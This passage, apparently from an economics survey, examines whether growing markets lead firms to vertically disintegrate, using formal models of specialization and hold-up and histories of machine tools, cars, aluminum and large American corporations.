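In one of de Fontenay and Hogendorn's cases, an industry can settle at either four integrated firms or five specialists, three in one input and two in the other. The five specialists produce more at lower cost, but the two that make the scarcer input earn more than the other three, so the firms have reason to disagree about who should make what. To specialize, each integrated firm must also close its capacity in one input and depend on others for it. If the existing firms refuse, the industry stays integrated. Refusing may also be in their interest, because the larger output lowers the price, and their profits fall if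 demand is not elastic.

The model leaves out a firm that makes only the input and is willing to lose money at first. In the worked example, such a firm could attract its first customer by charging slightly less than $0.50 above *c*. With one customer, it would lose about $800 a year. If it gained one customer a year, it would lose about $2,000 over four years, break even in the fifth and recover its losses by the ninth, ignoring interest. Customers could also promise in advance to buy. I therefore expect this kind of waiting to delay specialists more often than it prevents them, although a young industry's product may change within nine years.

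If firms could enlarge their resource over time, the cheapest arrangement would be one very large producer of each input selling to many makers of the final product. De Fontenay and Hogendorn believe that long-lived industries tend toward this arrangement and that only antitrust enforcement prevents the last few mergers, but they offer no data. If they are right, an old industry may come to resemble the case of restricted entry, in which further growth leads buyers to integrate.

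### Specialization inside the firm

A larger market can also lead a firm to divide labor more finely among its own workers, without creating new suppliers. Smith's pin-makers, for example, all worked for one employer. Chaney and Ossa (2012), in *Market Size, Division of Labor, and Firm Productivity*, model a firm that divides a long chain of tasks among teams. It takes *f* units of labor to train each team in one core task, and a team works less efficiently the further a task is from that core. Adding teams therefore increases the labor used for training but reduces the labor needed per unit of output.

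In the simplest version, where the inefficiency grows in proportion to the distance, a firm with *m* teams and output *y* needs *fm* + *y*/(2*m*) units of labor. Labor is lowest when *m* is the square root of *y*/(2*f*). If *f* is 2 and the firm makes 400 units, it needs 10 teams and 40 units of labor, or 0.10 per unit of output. At 1,600 units it needs 20 teams, and labor per unit falls to 0.05. With the original 10 teams it would have fallen only to 0.0625, so dividing labor more finely saves more than spreading the training labor over more units would save alone.

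This depends on each firm's output, which a larger market doesn't always raise. Chaney and Ossa assume that consumers become more sensitive to price when they buy less of each product. A larger market has more products, so consumers buy less of each, markups fall, and firms have to sell more to break even. If consumers' sensitivity to price never changed, new firms would absorb all the growth, and existing firms would keep the same size and number of teams.

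The worked example gives the opposite result for outside suppliers, who benefit when growth comes from more firms of the same size. Smith's proposition can therefore be true in both cases, but the finer division of labor appears inside firms in one and between them in the other. We can't use the model to predict which firms will own the teams, because it assumes that all the teams for a product belong to one firm. *The division of labor and the extent of the market* (Zhou, 2004) models the alternative that Stigler allowed for, in which firms in a larger market make fewer different goods.

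Chaney and Ossa also give a reason for Stigler's warning about copying American methods. Suppose a firm in a large country can train a team with 1.5 units of labor and makes 2,700 units of output, for which 30 teams are best. A firm in a small country that makes 400 units needs 40 units of labor with its own method and 10 teams. If it copies the foreign method, including the 30 teams, it needs about 52, because the labor spent training the extra teams outweighs the savings from training each team with less labor. If it used the foreign training method with 11 or 12 teams, it would need only about 35. The argument therefore applies only where a firm cannot adapt the method it imports.

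### Coordination costs as the limit

In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1994, first published 1992) argue that market size does not usually limit specialization. In their model, a team of *n* workers equally divides all the tasks for a product. Output per worker rises with *n*, because people who concentrate on fewer tasks have more reason to learn them well. But the coordination cost per worker also rises, because members of a larger team have more incentive to shirk and more opportunities to hold up or misunderstand each other.

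If coordination used no resources, everyone in the market would join one team, and only the number of people would limit the division of labor. Suppose instead that each worker in a team of *n* produces 20 times the square root of *n*, and that coordination uses up *n* units of that output. The best team then has 100 members. A town of 60 workers is too small for such a team, so market size limits the division of labor there, but growth from 1,000 workers to 100,000 does not change the best team size. That size would rise to 400 if coordination used half as much output at each team size, or if new knowledge doubled what a team of any given size can produce.

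Becker and Murphy's evidence consists mostly of everyday examples. Most pediatricians in a city do not specialize in particular childhood diseases, although there are plenty of patients. If they did, parents, who often don't know what is wrong with a child, would have to visit several specialists. Becker and Murphy argue that wherever many people in one place sell the same skill, the market could support a finer division of labor than it has. They also revisit Smith's pin example, asking why the several English pin factories did not combine and divide the work further.

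Becker and Murphy acknowledge that such examples can often be interpreted either way. The pin factories may have served separate local markets, and cities have both more customers and easier communication than small towns. Stigler used Birmingham's gun district to show what a large market makes possible, whereas Becker and Murphy cite it as a place where suppliers saved on transaction costs by settling near each other. They also report that the share of American doctors who were specialists rose from no more than 15 percent in the nineteenth century to over 75 percent in recent years, which is consistent with a growing market as well as growing knowledge.

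Firms in the formerly Communist countries are better evidence for Becker and Murphy's view. They report that these firms were large and extremely integrated compared with firms in market economies. Some of these countries had very large populations, so a shortage of potential users can hardly explain all of this. Central planning made it difficult to rely on outside suppliers.

The teams in this model may belong to one firm or to many, so the model mainly explains how finely people divide their work. But Becker and Murphy also make an objection that applies directly to Stigler: even if a stage is too small to support a specialist, its supplier can do other work too. For example, one café could roast coffee for the whole town and still serve its own customers.

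Whether a firm should carry out two activities itself depends partly on economies of scope, the savings from doing them together. Brander (1979), in *The Division of Labour and Increasing Returns to Scale*, argues that the truth of Smith's proposition that the size of the market limits the division of labour depends on how scale affects these savings, not on increasing returns. Suppose a workshop needs half a day of casting and half a day of polishing each day. One worker can do both, whereas two specialists would each be idle half the time. If output doubles, each job fills a day, and this reason for combining them disappears. However, a steel plant that saves heat by processing ingots while they are hot may keep its economy of scope at any size.

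The example of the café that roasts for its rivals also shows how much Stigler's argument depends on transaction costs. If *t* is zero, the make-or-buy condition holds as soon as there is any other user. Two firms that need 400 units each would save $1.25 a unit by having one of them supply both. Small scale can therefore keep several competing firms each doing a stage in-house only if buying from another firm carries a transaction cost.

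## Why cost curves alone do not decide who owns a stage

Forty cafés can have their coffee roasted cheaply without an independent roastery. One of them could buy a large machine and roast for the others, all forty could own a roastery as a cooperative, or one company could own the roastery and every café. Each arrangement puts 400 kilos a week through one machine, so the coffee costs $10.50 a kilo in all three. Increasing returns explain why the roasting should happen in one place, but not why a separate firm should own the roastery.

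Langlois (1988) makes this objection to Stigler in *Economic Change and the Boundaries of the Firm*. He describes a factory in which one stage of an assembly line runs at half its capacity. If sales double, the factory can add a second line and run both through that stage, so output doubles while total costs rise by less. A specialist serving two factories would make the same saving. Langlois concludes that Stigler showed that a large market divides labor more finely, but only assumed that separate firms would do the divided work.

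Stigler could answer that the rising costs of other stages stop any firm from owning everything. This works only if those costs rise with the size of the firm. If serving coffee gets harder because a café is crowded, a company can open forty cafés. Rising costs also don't stop cafés from owning a roastery together, or one café from roasting for its rivals.

The choice between these arrangements depends on how much it costs to deal with an outsider compared with managing the stage in-house. The make-or-buy condition represents this relative cost as one number, *t*, but does not specify what determines *t* or whether it changes as an industry ages.

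### Hold-up

Ronald Coase argued in a 1937 essay that firms exist because there is "a cost of using the price mechanism", such as the cost of finding and negotiating with a supplier. Oliver Williamson, who developed the idea from the 1970s, focused more on what can go wrong after the two sides agree. His central concept was asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside one trading relationship.

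Suppose a foundry can spend $100,000 on a machine that makes a part for one car maker. Running the machine costs another $50,000, the parts are worth $200,000 to the car maker, and the two agree on a price of $170,000. Once the machine is in place, the car maker offers less. The foundry has already spent the $100,000 and could get only $10,000 for the machine as scrap, so any price above $60,000 is better for it than scrapping the machine. If the two split the gain from trading equally, the price falls to $130,000 and the foundry loses $20,000 on the project. A foundry that expects this hold-up will not buy the machine, even though the project would have earned the two firms $50,000 together.

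If the car maker owns the foundry, nobody has a reason to renegotiate the price. But salaried managers have weaker incentives than independent suppliers and spend time competing for favors inside the firm, and senior managers end up with too many decisions to make. Williamson therefore predicts that firms will integrate when an investment is highly specific and otherwise buy from suppliers.

A long-term contract may also work in place of ownership. *Vertical Integration and Market Structure* (Bresnahan and Levin, 2012) discusses power stations built next to a coal mine and designed to burn its coal, which are about as specific to one supplier as an investment can be. Some station owners also own the mine, while others sign a long-term contract with it, and there is little evidence that the integrated stations perform better.

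The best-known case of hold-up is equally uncertain. Fisher Body made metal car bodies for General Motors, which bought a stake in it in 1919 and signed a ten-year contract that paid Fisher its costs plus a margin. In 1926 General Motors bought the rest of Fisher. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that Fisher had exploited the contract by using a needlessly expensive manufacturing process. Coase and Robert Freeland replied in 2000 that the two companies were already very close, with a Fisher brother on General Motors' board, and that they may have merged because of a dispute over whether to expand an old plant or build a new one. Bresnahan and Levin observe that both accounts fit transaction-cost economics, which makes the theory useful for organizing histories but hard to refute.

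Statistical studies generally support Williamson. Scott Masten, for example, studied the nearly 2,000 inputs of one aerospace project in 1984. The contractor made over 90 percent of the inputs that were both complex and specific to it, but less than 1 percent of those that were neither. Lafontaine and Slade (2007) acknowledge in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* that many such studies have unresolved statistical problems, but the evidence as a whole overcame much of their skepticism. Bresnahan and Levin are more doubtful, because very few of these studies measure how much hold-up or haggling cost.

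Their other criticism is directly relevant to Stigler's argument. Masten counted an input as specific if the contractor was its only user. But an input may have only one user either because of its design or because the market is too small for a second. Some of the apparent effect of asset specificity may therefore be an effect of market size.

### How a thicker market reduces hold-up

Bresnahan and Levin combine the two theories by considering a product that needs two inputs, in a market so small that it can support only one producer of each. If the two producers are separate firms, neither has anyone else to deal with, and they are likely to haggle and hold each other up, so it is better for one firm to own both. Once the market is large enough to support several producers of each input, a firm facing unreasonable terms can go elsewhere, and specialists can trade safely.

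Suppose a second car maker could use the same parts and would pay the foundry $160,000 for them. The foundry now has no reason to accept less than that from its original customer. If the foundry and that customer again split the remaining gain equally, the price is $180,000 and the foundry earns $30,000, so it buys the machine. The second buyer makes the same machine less specific to one customer.

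This account completes Stigler's argument by explaining why firms in a small industry might each roast their own coffee even though one could serve them all, and why *t* should fall as the industry grows. It also fits the earlier result that growth favors specialists when it comes from more users, since the foundry is no safer if demand doubles because the only car maker has doubled in size.

Paul Joskow found in 1987 that power stations in the eastern United States, which could easily buy from several coal suppliers, signed fairly short contracts. Those in the West had fewer suppliers, and their contracts could last fifteen years or more. Stephen Pirrong found a similar difference in ocean shipping. Grain travels in general-purpose ships hired one voyage at a time. Iron ore needs special ships and has few buyers and sellers, so steelmakers either own the ships or sign long contracts, typically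 before anyone builds them. But firms in both of these thin markets often protected themselves by contract, so a thin market explains why they wanted protection better than it explains why some of them chose ownership.

McLaren (2000), in *"Globalization" and Vertical Structure*, adds that the thickness of a market depends on the firms' own choices. When a firm integrates, it leaves the market for inputs, and the remaining firms have fewer potential partners. If the second car maker builds its own foundry, the independent foundry again depends on the first car maker, which may then have to integrate too. Two identical countries can therefore end up with different systems, one with integrated firms and the other with many independent suppliers. International trade makes integration less attractive by giving firms in both countries more potential partners. Firms in de Fontenay and Hogendorn's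 model also wait for each other before they specialize, but because nobody is yet set up to trade with them, rather than because they fear being exploited, as in McLaren's model.

However, McLaren (2003) argues in *Trade and Market Thickness* that a thick market can weaken long-run relationships between firms. A supplier that can easily find another customer has less to lose by disappointing its current one.

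Growth in the number of users also protects the specialist's investment before it protects the users, so Stigler's cafés have the least protection when they most need it. The first specialist roastery has forty customers and nothing to fear from any one of them, but each café has only one roastery to buy from and may already have sold its roasting machine. A careful café would keep its machine for a while or insist on a long contract.

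Market growth may also fail to bring in more firms. Bresnahan and Levin cite John Sutton's work on industries in which companies can always attract more customers by spending more on research or advertising. In these industries, a larger market may lead to larger budgets rather than more competitors, so a few firms continue to dominate however much demand grows, and buyers have no more suppliers to choose from.

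### Whose investment matters more

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that joint ownership protects the owner's investment at the expense of the other side's, whereas in Williamson's account it protects everybody's. An owner keeps the machines and buildings if the relationship breaks down, and so can bargain for a larger share of the profits. This encourages the owner to invest, but a former supplier who is now a manager has less reason to, because he would keep none of those assets if he left. Ownership should therefore go to the party whose investment matters more, and if both matter, the firms may do best to stay separate.

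*Vertical Integration and Technology* (Acemoglu, Griffith and colleagues, 2010) models this with a producer and a supplier who divide the gains from trade equally after each has invested. Suppose the supplier provides 40 percent of the producer's inputs and could get half the usual revenue by selling elsewhere. Suppose also that half of the supplier's investment would be lost if the producer owned everything and the supplier left. The table applies the paper's formulas to these invented values and shows how much each would invest, as a share of the amount that would be best for both together.

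| | Producer's investment | Supplier's investment |
|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | 80% | 75% |
| Producer owns both | 100% | 25% |

With these values, owning both is worthwhile for the producer only if the producer's investment adds more than about 2.2 times as much output per unit as the supplier's. If the supplier could not sell elsewhere, it would invest only 50 percent as a separate firm, and the threshold would fall to about 1.8. So a thicker market favors separate firms in this theory too, but here the reason is that it gives the supplier more incentive to invest.

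Acemoglu and colleagues tested the theory on data from 1996 to 2001 for 46,392 British manufacturing firms with at least twenty employees. They used official input-output tables to find 3,840 pairs of industries in which one supplied the other. For each firm and each input it needed, they recorded whether the firm owned a plant in the supplying industry, which was true in about 0.9 percent of nearly three million cases. They measured how much investment mattered in each industry by the industry's research and development spending as a share of value added, using figures from 1994 and 1995.

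As the theory predicts, firms were more likely to own a supplying plant when the producing industry did a lot of research, and less likely when the supplying industry did. Both effects were tiny for an average input, which made up only 1 percent of the producer's costs. They were considerable for an input that made up 20 percent of costs, where a one-standard-deviation increase in the producing industry's research raised the probability of integration by about 1.4 percentage points, and a similar increase in the supplying industry's research lowered it by almost 2 points.

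These opposite effects are hard to reconcile with a simple version of Williamson's theory, in which research on either side should make integration more likely. But the test has several weaknesses. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their results as correlations, not causal effects. They could see that a firm owned a plant in a supplying industry, but not whether the plant supplied the firm. The difference on the supplier's side also disappears in a simple comparison of supplying industries that do more research with those that do less. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to the relationship being nonlinear.

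They also found that integration was less common when the supplying industry had more firms, which supports the argument about thick markets, but more common when the producing industry had more firms. They regard both findings as consistent with theory, but the second fits poorly with their own model, because more producers should make it easier for a supplier to sell elsewhere. It also fits poorly with Stigler's theory, since more producers should mean more customers for a specialist. The number of firms is only a rough measure of market size, so this finding doesn't refute either theory.

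In Grossman and Hart's theory, unlike Stigler's, an industry's growth affects integration only so far as it gives suppliers other customers. If the most valuable improvements come at first from the firm that designs the final product, and later from the firms that make its parts, the industry should vertically disintegrate even if it stops growing. If the designer's investments remain more important, the industry may stay integrated at any size.

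### Teaching and persuading suppliers

Suppliers in a new industry often don't understand what the buyer wants, though both accounts of hold-up assume they do. Langlois, drawing on Morris Silver's 1984 work, argues that this can be the main reason to integrate. An entrepreneur with an unfamiliar product has to explain it to people with the necessary skills and persuade them that it will sell. Unless convinced, they will demand a high price to make up for the risk of buying equipment that may turn out to be useless. It can be cheaper to hire people with those skills and direct them, because an employee can work from instructions without the detailed specification of the finished part that a contractor needs.

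Silver's entrepreneur would prefer not to integrate, because it forces him to spend time on activities he is not good at. He would gladly share his secret if anyone believed it. Langlois contrasts this with David Teece's account, in which an innovator integrates to stop others from taking the profits. Teece's example is container shipping, which needed both new ships and new port equipment, each useless without the other. Trucks were much less of a problem, because many people already owned trailers that were easy to modify.

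Like Adelman, Langlois points out that Stigler's argument concerns how large a market is, not how fast it is changing. When change is rapid, many stages have to change together, which is hard to arrange among independent firms. Langlois therefore expects fast-growing industries to be more integrated than slow-growing ones of the same size, which is the opposite of Stigler's prediction if one reads "growing" literally. The table gives his four cases.

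| | Small market | Large market |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change | Little division of labor, mostly in-house (the Scottish Highlands in 1776) | Fine division of labor among separate firms (nineteenth-century gunmaking) |
| Rapid change | Little division of labor, mostly in-house (small high-tech start-ups) | Fine division of labor inside large firms (the big corporations of the nineteenth century) |

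If an industry grows gradually, Langlois agrees with Stigler's account of its whole life. If it grows in bursts, he expects firms to integrate during the burst and hand stages over to suppliers later, once potential suppliers can see that the product sells. He admits that learning can also favor integration, because the managers of an integrated firm get better at running it. Silver thought that, on balance, learning favors outside suppliers. But if their advantage is small, firms may keep the structure they started with, so two industries of the same size can be structured differently because one grew steadily and the other in bursts.

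This gives a reason for Adelman's observation that fast-growing firms often set up their own sources of supply. It also makes mature industries poor evidence for Stigler's theory. By the time an industry matures, its market has usually grown and the knowledge has spread, and either change could explain why firms buy more of their inputs.

Langlois's evidence consists mainly of examples, and the early computer industry shows that novelty does not always lead to integration. According to Bresnahan and Levin, IBM developed its mainframes together with their tape drives, printers and operating systems. It already sold data-processing machines to businesses and knew what they wanted. The founders of the personal computer industry did not know what their customers would want. Apple was more integrated than most, but different companies generally developed the computers, disk drives and software,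 and common standards let them work together. When nobody knew which design would succeed, it was useful for many firms to try different ones. Silver's argument applies best to an entrepreneur who knows what the parts should be but can't convince anyone else.

### Why firms bother to make outside supply cheaper

Knowledge about a product may spread without anyone intending it, but firms can also work to reduce transaction costs. Jacobides and Winter (2003), in *Capabilities, Transaction Costs, and Evolution*, argue that firms do this when they are good at different stages. Suppose one firm can make a part for $8 and assemble it for $12, while another can make it for $12 and assemble it for $8. Each spends $20 on a finished unit. If the first made all the parts and the second did all the assembly, a unit would cost $16, so they could spend up to $4 a unit on dealing with each other without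 being worse off. If both firms were equally good at both stages, they would have no such reason to trade.

That $4 is an incentive to work out how to describe the part, test it and write a contract for it. Once one firm has done this, others can copy it, and buying becomes cheaper for the whole industry. Specialists then learn more about their own stage, which may widen the differences that made trade worthwhile. But as firms imitate each other and the least efficient ones close, the remaining firms become more alike and have less to gain from making trade easier.

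Jacobides and Winter accept Stigler's view that industries usually begin integrated, and they also explain how a market for a stage comes into being. In their account, market size has a further effect because a standard contract costs about as much to write for a hundred transactions as for a million, which gives a large industry more reason to pay for one.

Jacobides and Winter's main example is mortgage banking. American banks once made home loans and collected the payments themselves, and selling a batch of loans was unusual and complicated. Bresnahan and Levin describe how this changed as standard contracts, rating agencies and rules for transferring the right to foreclose developed. Lenders could then sell their loans to investors, but this also gave them less reason to care whether borrowers would repay.

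Chemical manufacturers also used to design their own plants, even though much of what they learned from one plant was useful for the next. Specialist engineering firms could have spread this knowledge across the industry, but according to Nathan Rosenberg's history, which Bresnahan and Levin summarize, they did not emerge immediately because someone first had to work out exactly what such a firm would sell. Once these firms existed, smaller companies could enter the industry without needing enough plants to justify the cost of a design department, and the engineering firms gained more customers.

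## Histories of machine tools, cars, aluminum and the large corporation

The history of one industry can show the order of events, such as whether car makers bought engines before or after they built engine plants, and the reasons people gave at the time, but not how typical that order is, partly because the surviving records are a poor sample. In *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, McDougall (1966) tried to measure the growth of the American machine tool industry. He contacted twenty-one companies with nineteenth-century roots. Most replied that they no longer had their early records, and companies that had failed could not reply. For the years before 1881 he had to rely on a single firm, Brown and Sharpe of Providence, Rhode Island.

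The same caution applies to Ford and to the meatpacker Swift, which historians study because they became famous. Stigler claimed only that growing industries typically become less vertically integrated, so one contrary case can't refute him. But a case can show which of his reasons applied and what he overlooked.

### Machine tools

A machine tool is a powered machine that shapes metal, such as a lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting edge. Factories use machine tools to make other machines. Early American cotton mills and gun factories could buy few of them, so they built their own. The machine shop in Lowell, Massachusetts, began in 1814 as part of a textile company in Waltham. According to the National Park Service's *Lowell Machine Shop*, the shop then passed to a second textile company and to the owners of Lowell's canals, and became an independent company in 1845.

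Independent shops did not specialize at first. British engineers who reported on American industry in 1854 found works that built locomotives, spinning machinery and tools side by side, partly because demand for a single product was often too small to keep a large works busy. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, quotes their report and dates the start of specialization to about 1840. Before then, machinery was so expensive to transport that each maker served a small area and built many different things. As railroads made freight cheaper, many new makers appeared who each built a narrow range of machines. This fits Smith's proposition. However, railroads also needed metalworking machines for their own workshops, so the dates alone don't show whether cheaper freight or a large new customer mattered more.

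Joseph Brown, the inventor behind Brown and Sharpe, tried to specialize in machine tools in the 1830s, but he found too few customers and made clocks instead (Thomson 2010, *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*). In the late 1850s his company began to mass-produce sewing machines under contract and needed better tools to make them. It developed several, used them in its own factory and also sold them.

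Its first sale, in 1861, was to an armory that made rifles for the Union army. Frederick Howe, who ran the armory, asked Brown to build turret lathes, which hold several cutting tools on a revolving head. Howe had invented these lathes at an earlier gunmaker, Robbins and Lawrence, which sold machine tools as well as guns. ETHW's *ASME-Landmark:Robbins & Lawrence Machine Shop*, a page on an engineering history site, calls Robbins and Lawrence the first large-scale exporter of machine tools and adds that some of its employees later founded other companies.

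Brown and Sharpe took a long time to become mainly a toolmaker. McDougall found that its sewing machines brought in more than its machine tools until 1885, and that machine tools first made up over half of its sales in 1898. He concluded that the United States had no distinct machine tool industry until about 1900. For almost four decades, the company sold tools to other manufacturers while still making its own sewing machines. It gradually changed from a firm that made tools for itself into a specialist that sold them, a transition that Stigler's account skips.

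### Why several industries mattered more than one

Rosenberg argued that toolmakers could eventually specialize because many industries needed the same few operations, which he called technological convergence. Makers of products as different as rifles, sewing machines and bicycles all had to turn, drill, mill and grind metal accurately, so a toolmaker could sell to all of them. In *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned about the machine tool industry*, Bresnahan (2019) applies the idea to computing and emphasizes Rosenberg's point that competing toolmakers built up a common pool of knowledge.

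In the earlier worked example, four firms made their own input because sharing a supplier would have saved them only about $1.88 a unit, less than the $2 it cost to deal with one. If a second industry also has four such firms and they can use the same supplier, sharing among all eight saves about $2.19 a unit, so all of them buy even though neither industry has grown.

The table gives the number of machine tools that Brown and Sharpe shipped to some of its main groups of customers, from McDougall's figures.

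| Customer's product | 1880–84 | 1885–89 | 1890–94 | 1895–99 | 1900–04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing and shoe machines | 120 | 88 | 93 | 140 | 253 |
| Electrical equipment | 60 | 49 | 157 | 538 | 797 |
| Calculators and cash registers | 9 | 13 | 101 | 183 | 716 |
| Bicycles | 0 | 27 | 32 | 267 | 78 |
| Cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 268 |

Brown and Sharpe sold 189 fewer machines to bicycle makers in 1900–04 than in the previous five years, when the bicycle boom was at its height. A toolmaker that served only bicycle makers would have lost most of its business, but Brown and Sharpe sold 213 more machines to car makers and 533 more to makers of calculators and cash registers. The figures are incomplete because about 38 percent of the machines the company shipped up to 1904 went to sales agents or to buyers whose industry McDougall could not identify. However, those machines would have to be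 very unevenly distributed to change this pattern.

Techniques also moved from one industry to another. Rosenberg cites locomotive builders, who made crankpins on turret lathes that had been developed to make bicycle wheel hubs. Henry Leland, who ran Brown and Sharpe's sewing machine department, persuaded Brown in the 1870s to design a grinding machine, and the company sold it widely. Thomson traced 106 prominent workers at the company and found that almost 70 percent left for other firms. More than a third of those who left founded new firms, some of which made tools. He also found that the four leading toolmaking states had 29 percent of the country's machinery workers in the early twentieth century but 44 percent of its lathe patents. This suggests that people learned to improve tools by making them for sale as well as by using them, though Thomson warns that such correlations do not prove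 what caused the inventions.

This history supports Stigler's claim that firms stop doing a stage of production themselves once there is enough demand for it, but an industry's own age and size are poor guides to when that happens. A small, young industry can use existing specialists if older industries already need the same operations.

### Cars

The car industry did find suppliers. Leland later opened a machine shop in Detroit that made engines for the car maker Ransom Olds. The Dodge brothers' shop made transmissions for Olds, and in 1903 it built the engines and most of the running gear for Henry Ford's first cars. Carriage makers supplied bodies. Many early car companies were therefore assemblers, which needed little equipment and could use their suppliers' credit. Others were former bicycle makers, and the American bicycle industry had begun in 1878 in a corner of a sewing machine factory.

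This was the opposite of what Stigler expected from a young industry, but it fits Adelman's view that a new industry begins by rearranging resources already available. Ford and General Motors then integrated while output grew rapidly. Ford made roughly 10,000 cars in 1909 and well over 1.5 million in 1923. During those years it began making most of its own parts, and it went on to produce some of its own steel and glass and to buy mines, forests and a railroad. General Motors grew by acquiring car companies and parts makers, including Fisher Body.

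In *Explaining Vertical Integration: Lessons from the American Automobile Industry* (1989), Richard Langlois and Paul Robertson argued that Ford integrated mainly because its engineers had found new ways to make parts. Outside suppliers used older methods, and it was easier for Ford to make the parts than to teach suppliers how and persuade them to invest. At General Motors, securing enough parts in a fast-growing market mattered more. The evidence is a narrative of a few large companies, but the order of events supports their account of Ford, which had bought from outside suppliers for years before its methods changed.

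Size is a second possible explanation, since a large enough firm gains nothing by sharing a supplier. In the early 1920s Ford made about half of all American cars, while smaller companies still bought their engines from specialists such as Continental. That is what we would expect if size mattered. But the smaller companies also had no new production methods to teach suppliers, so this comparison doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

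Later events favor Langlois and Robertson. The car companies remained enormous but came to rely more on outside suppliers. *The vanishing hand* (Langlois, 2003) reports that many independent firms began making spare parts in the 1920s, when there were more old cars to repair and designs had become more standardized. In the 1990s American car makers gave subcontractors more of the work, and General Motors and Ford eventually spun off their parts divisions as Delphi and Visteon. If size alone had led the companies to integrate, they would have had no reason to reverse course while they were still so large.

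In *Does Transaction Misalignment Matter for Firm Survival at All Stages of the Industry Life Cycle?* (2007), Nicholas Argyres and Lyda Bigelow studied whether a much larger group of early American car makers made or bought their engines. Transaction-cost theory recommends that a firm make engines that are specific to its own cars and buy standard ones. Firms that did otherwise were more likely to fail during the shakeout, when the number of car makers fell sharply, but not before it.

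A firm in a young industry may therefore survive for years whether it makes its inputs or buys them. If so, we can learn little from its choice about which is cheaper. This equally weakens the early assemblers as evidence against Stigler and any young industry that integrated as evidence for him.

### Aluminum

Miners dig bauxite, a refinery turns it into a white powder called alumina, and a smelter uses a great deal of electricity to turn the alumina into aluminum. Each ton of aluminum takes about four tons of bauxite. World output grew from roughly 1.5 million tons of aluminum in 1950 to about 15 million in 1980, and for most of that time six large companies that owned mines, refineries and smelters dominated the industry. On a simple reading of Stigler, a tenfold increase in demand should have created many independent bauxite and alumina producers.

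John Stuckey explained why it did not in *Vertical Integration and Joint Ventures in the Aluminum Industry* (1983). Bauxite is cheap relative to its weight, so hauling it long distances adds a lot to its cost. Deposits also differ chemically, and engineers design each refinery for a particular kind of ore. Once a refinery is built, few mines can suitably supply it, and each mine has few refineries to sell to. Mines and refineries are expensive and last for decades, so separate owners would each be exposed to hold-up.

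Jean-François Hennart compared aluminum with tin in a 1988 study. Tin concentrate is valuable enough to ship long distances, and smelters can process concentrate from many different mines, so tin companies were much less integrated than aluminum companies. The comparison is useful because both industries mine and refine a metal for world markets, although two metals are a very small sample.

The aluminum industry grew largely by adding mines and refineries that were tied to each other, so an existing refinery gained few new places to buy ore. In the make-or-buy condition, total demand rose, but *R*, the demand from other users whom one supplier could serve, rose much less. Aluminum is therefore weaker evidence against Smith than it first appears, because the market that each mine and refinery could reach stayed small. It is still evidence against using an industry's total output to predict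 how integrated it will be.

### Chandler's large corporations

Alfred Chandler, a business historian at Harvard, made the best-known case that growth leads to integration. *The Visible Hand* (1977) and *Scale and Scope* (1990) describe how large American companies took over successive stages of production and distribution from about 1880 and put salaried managers in charge of work that markets had coordinated. The first book's title contrasts these managers with Smith's invisible hand.

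These companies grew in conditions that should have favored specialists. American population and income rose quickly after the Civil War, and railroads and the telegraph joined local markets into a national one. Langlois reports that the cost of shipping wheat from Chicago to New York by lake and rail fell by 72 percent between 1869 and 1902. Wheat cost 69 percent more in New York City than in Iowa in 1870, but only 19 percent more by 1910.

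Independent wholesalers lost much of their business to the manufacturers' own sales departments. Chandler's explanation was partly that wholesalers had the advantage of handling more goods than any of their customers, until large manufacturers caught up. The same effect of firm size may help explain Ford's integration. Manufacturers had also standardized their products, so they had less need for merchants who could handle many kinds of goods. John D. Rockefeller said that Standard Oil had to sell two, three or four gallons of oil where people had sold one before, and could not rely on existing traders to do it.

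Chandler put more weight on throughput, the amount of material that moves through a plant in a given time. Suppose a slaughterhouse has fixed costs of $10,000 a week. These costs come to $1 an animal if it handles 10,000 cattle, but $2.50 if railcars arrive late and it handles only 4,000. A small workshop that spends most of its money on materials and piecework wages loses much less when supplies are late. According to Chandler, companies with expensive plants integrated so that their managers could keep materials moving.

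In the 1870s dealers shipped live cattle by rail from the West to eastern cities. Gustavus Swift, a meatpacker, saw that he could save on freight and run a much larger slaughterhouse if he killed the cattle in the West and shipped only the meat. To do this he needed refrigerated railcars, ice along the route, and cold warehouses in the cities where he sold the meat. Each of these was of little use to him without the others, and he found it cheaper to provide many of them himself than to persuade separate owners to cooperate.

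Economic historians disagree about how much of this was protection against hold-up. Daniel Raff and Peter Temin argued that even the owner of an icehouse could have exploited Swift if no other icehouse was nearby when a trainload of meat needed ice. Langlois replies that ice was an ordinary product, and that Swift could have found another supplier in the long run. He thinks Swift worried about every kind of interruption, including those caused by incompetence. Wachter's *Vertical Integration in Late Nineteenth Century U.S. Industry* combines the two ideas. It attributes integration partly to uncertainty and partly to the growing amount of specialized equipment, and finds the histories of Swift and Carnegie Steel consistent with this. None of these accounts relies on the market being too small to support specialists.

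Chandler set out to explain big business, however, so his companies are a selected group. Small manufacturers grew alongside them and supplied many of their inputs. Adelman's value-added figures show no clear trend for American manufacturing as a whole. They can't be used to judge how typical the large companies were, because they would not show that Swift's packing plants, railcars and warehouses had a single owner.

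### Langlois's "vanishing hand"

Langlois accepts Chandler's account of the late nineteenth century but treats it as an episode in a longer movement toward specialization. He starts before the Civil War, when high transport costs kept most American markets small and local. Craftsmen carried out all or most stages of production themselves. General merchants traded whatever was profitable, from coffee to iron, because no single trade was large enough to support them. After 1815, as population and trade grew, merchants began to specialize in particular goods or services, nearly always as separate firms, which is close to what Stigler would have predicted.

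The railroads then enlarged markets faster than suppliers, wholesalers and commercial institutions could adapt. Companies such as Swift's had to reorganize many stages at once, so they integrated. Langlois argues that markets later caught up as more suppliers learned to do the work, standards made it easier to divide a product between firms, and new technology often reduced the size at which a plant was efficient. Chandler himself had said something similar in 1992. Williamson had suggested that Ford, Singer and others integrated too far. Chandler replied that when these companies invested, suppliers could not provide a steady flow of the specialized goods they needed, but that more suppliers became able to as the industries grew.

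Langlois graphs the argument. One axis is the thickness of markets, and the other is what he calls the urgency of buffering, meaning how badly a production process suffers if the flow of materials varies. Firms integrate when this urgency is high relative to market thickness. In his account, urgency rose steeply in the late nineteenth century, then levelled off and fell, while markets kept getting thicker. He marks 1880 as the year American industry crossed into integration and 1990 as the year it crossed back, and calls both dates arbitrary.

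His strongest evidence comes from the end of the century:

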